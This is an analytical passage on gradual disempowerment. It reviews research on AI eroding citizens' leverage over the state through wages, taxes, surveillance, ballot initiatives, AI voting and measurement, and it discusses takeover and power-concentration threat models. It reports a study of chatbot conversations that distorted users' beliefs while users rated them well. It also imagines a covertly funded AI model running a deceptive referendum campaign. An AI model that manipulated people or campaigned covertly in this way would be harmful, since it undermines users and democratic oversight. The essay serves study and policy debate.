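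Citizens lose leverage over a government when it depends less on their taxes. If citizens' taxes provide 80 per cent of its revenue, and people who pay a quarter of those taxes refuse to pay in protest, the government loses 20 per cent of its income. If AI companies provide 80 per cent of the revenue instead, and citizens only 20 per cent, the same protest costs the government 5 per cent.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to be worth preserving, and says the rest of the argument depends on it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, accepts that policy often follows existing inequalities of power. This weakens any claim that citizens are in control now. But people whom politicians ignore, such as a cleaner whose representative never answers her letters,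 may have the most to lose, because they may have little leverage beyond their ability to strike.

### Whether AI would end that need

Workers have received about 60 per cent of the value of American output for more than a century. Earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, and people moved to new tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this pattern because it can learn the new tasks too. A long fall in workers' share would be good evidence that they are right.

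Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that wages could disappear, but points out that people would still own the machines and could tax what AI systems earned. He suggests the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the annual return. Citizens would then have an income that didn't depend on a new handout each year.

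In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more. They already rely on it for both, as Davidson noted, but losing its protection would be worse. Someone whose savings the state seizes today can go back to work, which wouldn't be an option if their labour had no value.

Taxing AI has a similar drawback. *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI and urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for schools and pensions, but the government would then depend on AI companies for its budget, and citizens would depend on the government.

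### Whether voting and protest would lose their force

Surveillance used to require many people. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) recalls that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or about one for every 60. An AI agent could watch each citizen at a fraction of the cost.

The East German regime fell despite having the Stasi, its secret police. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. A government that relies on people to use force is limited by what those people are willing to do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated forces would remove this check, as they would in an AI-enabled coup.

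There is some evidence that AI already weakens protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But China already lacked competitive national elections, so the study shows AI strengthening an authoritarian government, not turning a democracy into one.

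### Whether competition leaves any choice

Kulveit and colleagues cite a study of rivalry between states which argues that "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory". The argument is most convincing for defence. A country whose air defences wait for a person's decision could lose a war to one whose defences don't. A benefits office that keeps human caseworkers will cost more and may be slower, but it has no rival that could defeat it. Ministers will still want to save money, but voters can choose to pay for human decisions.

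Davidson doubts that even fierce competition would force leaders to give up control. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He also gives a good reason why cooperation might fail. To trust another country's promise about its AI, a government would have to inspect the AI's code and training data, and the other country might refuse for fear of losing its secrets.

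### Whether voters could reverse course

Voters in a democracy would keep their legal powers throughout these handovers. Davidson makes a similar point about leaders, who would still hold their offices and could order changes. Kulveit replies that formal power doesn't always bring real power. Much of the British government acts in the name of the king, who decides almost none of what it does.

The example only partly supports his argument. As another participant in the discussion objected, British kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament fought and executed one and later overthrew another. People noticed who was taking power and what was at stake, whereas citizens might not notice a gradual transfer to software.

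The legal power to take decisions back from AI is also less useful if doing so becomes very difficult. Suppose a benefits ministry replaces its 5,000 caseworkers with AI over ten years, and voters then elect a party that promises to bring back human decisions. Parliament can change the law in a week, but the ministry has to train 5,000 people, and nobody on its staff has decided a case for years. If the ministry had kept 500 caseworkers to decide a random tenth of cases, they could have trained the others, and the public could have compared their decisions with the AI's. The 500 would have kept much less of their skill if they had only approved the AI's decisions.

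The ministry's problem is serious but not permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The evidence that people are losing influence is already much stronger than the evidence that they couldn't regain it. Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help, which is true as long as the institutions that would respond aren't being weakened too.

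His strongest objection is that some people would keep power. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, he expects power to end up with a small group of officials, executives and investors. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This is a good argument against the paper's claim about humanity as a whole, but ordinary citizens would lose their influence in either case.

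### Whether AI could help citizens and warn leaders

Page describes a future in which AI gives citizens more power. An AI agent could compare a politician's claim with the evidence and with what the politician said five years ago, a job that now takes time and expertise. In Brazil, activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor in 2016. Its software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them.

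Tools like Rosie make it easier to hold politicians to account, but it still takes a prosecutor or a majority of voters to punish a false expense claim. Page also sets a demanding condition: the agents must serve each user's interests, and AI companies must have little central influence over the agents' answers.

Davidson expects honest AI advisers to prevent the worst outcomes, because leaders will want to know if they are about to lose power. Kulveit asks whom the advisers would serve. If they serve the state as an institution, its human leaders may end up approving whatever the advisers recommend. If they serve the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship.

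Honest advice may also be unpopular. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. According to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, ratings were poor when users seemed to have acted on the answers, so people may learn from their mistakes. But training a chatbot on immediate ratings could make its advice worse.

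Even an honest adviser can miss a problem if nobody asks about it. Suppose 40 departments each ask whether AI should take over one kind of decision, and the adviser correctly answers each time that AI would save money and make fewer mistakes. No minister has asked what will happen if the government acts on all 40 answers. A parliament could fix this by requiring an annual report on the combined effect of these handovers.

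### Attempts to measure the trend

That report would need a measure of how much people still decide. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say no widely accepted measure exists in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They propose counting the coalitions that can settle a decision, measuring how small those coalitions can be and recording who belongs to them.

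For example, any three members of a five-person licensing board can form a majority, so there are ten possible coalitions of three. If AI systems replace two members, only one of those coalitions consists entirely of people, and they can overrule the AI systems only if all three agree. Replacing a third member is no bigger a step than replacing the first, but people can then no longer win a vote without an AI system's support, and the three AI systems can decide every application by themselves.

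| Board | Coalitions of three people | Coalitions that include both | Coalitions of three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The count would miss an AI system that has no vote but chooses which applications the board sees. Moon and Boudreaux therefore treat control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose power. The count would also miss five people who approve whatever the software recommends.

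Figures on how widely people use AI are even less informative. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such figures can't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. A councillor who asks AI to explain a budget and one who lets it decide her vote would both count as users. The post suggests adding interviews with the people involved.

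The largest set of real data comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that the most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. In a separate set that users had sent in as feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. Most cases concerned subjects such as relationships and health, so the study offers little evidence on whether citizens are losing influence over the state.

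### Ballot initiatives that are too easy to launch

Citizens could also lose influence through ballot initiatives, which appear to give them more. In some countries and American states, people who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to a public vote. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, calls such initiatives a "safety valve" because they let voters act on grievances that politicians ignore. He fears that AI could make them so cheap and frequent that they destabilise democracy.

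He imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded AI model detects public anger about immigration. It drafts an initiative for mass deportations, finds sympathetic voters and directs the volunteers who collect their signatures. This work used to take activists years, but the model does it in days. Invented mothers and retired soldiers then argue for the measure online, and it passes with 58 per cent of the vote.

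The first half of this story is more believable than the second. AI can already draft laws and organise supporters, but the experiments on covert persuasion found much smaller effects than a campaign like this would probably need. A large number of initiatives could still do harm even if AI persuaded nobody. A voter who spends two hours preparing for a ballot has 30 minutes for each measure if there are four, but only three minutes if there are 40. A well-funded group could then pass a bad measure that voters would have rejected if they had read it properly.

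Requiring more signatures would reduce the number of ballot measures, but it would hurt volunteers more than groups that can pay for collectors. Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms. These would help voters judge a campaign's material but wouldn't give them more time. Oregon has tried a method that does save voters time, in which a panel of randomly chosen citizens studies a measure for several days and writes a short statement for the official voters' pamphlet. A state could use such panels for every measure and limit each ballot to the number they can study. It would then need a fair way to choose which measures go on the ballot, such as a lottery.

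### Votes for AI systems

A more radical change would be to give AI systems their own votes, which no country does. Even if some future systems could suffer and therefore deserved a say, their owners could copy them to gain votes.

Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and gives one vote to every AI system it recognises as a person. One system copies itself once a day, and every copy does the same. After 24 days there are 2²⁴ systems, or about 16.8 million, and they outnumber the human voters for the first time. A baby born on the first day has to wait 18 years to vote. If each copy costs one dollar to run until polling day, whoever pays for them has bought a majority of the votes for under 17 million dollars. The copies also think alike, so all their votes express a single opinion.

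The same problem would arise with "ems", hypothetical copies of human minds that run on computers. A comment on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among ems, says that giving each copy a vote would force a country to restrict copying severely. The alternative would be a large majority of copies without votes.

There are several ways to prevent this, all with drawbacks. If all copies share one vote, a developer can train 1,000 slightly different systems and call each an original. An 18-year waiting period only delays the problem, since the owner can make 10 million copies and wait. A country could also fix the AI systems' total share of the vote at, say, 5 per cent. The systems could then not outvote humans, but each of the 16.8 million systems would have about a thirtieth of a human vote, which would be hard to defend if they really were humans' moral equals.

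Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could have stronger claims than humans, partly because there could be so many of them. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that some might also gain far more well-being than a person from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that applying today's rules to them unchanged could be disastrous for humans. They propose reforming moral norms and institutions, and planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create.

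They use resources to illustrate the possible compromise. Giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent would be almost as good for the digital minds as giving them everything. It could also leave humans very well off, if digital minds made the world rich enough. But this doesn't settle who should vote, because humans with 0.01 per cent of the votes would have no democratic means of defending their share of the resources. Advance planning is therefore the most useful part of the proposal for politics. A country has to limit copying before it grants AIs any votes, because 16.8 million AI voters could repeal the limit.

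### How experts rank the political risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Two of the five risks rated most severe, the centralisation of power and false information, are directly political.

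| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

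The order within this group means little, because the scores are so close. The estimates of catastrophe are also hard to interpret, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. One bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so experts who had money in mind were using a much lower threshold than those thinking of democracy.

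When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, the most common were weapons and cyberattacks (chosen by 26.8 per cent), the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent), and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Overreliance on AI, the listed risk that most resembles a series of small handovers, ranked eighth among these concerns but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything that worries experts. Experts may also find it hard to imagine a process that could take decades causing a catastrophe within five years.

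The experts thought that AI users and the wider public were most vulnerable to the risks, but that developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, the public will have less and less power to make developers and governments act.

### Britain's call for permanent human control

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would have four aims: AI that does what people want and that they can stop when it goes wrong, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

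Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The first aim addresses AI systems that disobey their operators better than it addresses a gradual handover. Every AI system in the benefits ministry could obey the ministry and have a working off switch, while the ministry loses the staff it would need to use the switch. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but this leaves open how many decisions those governments should keep for people. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and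 the armed forces. A compact based on this idea could require, for example, that people always hold at least three of the five seats on a licensing board.
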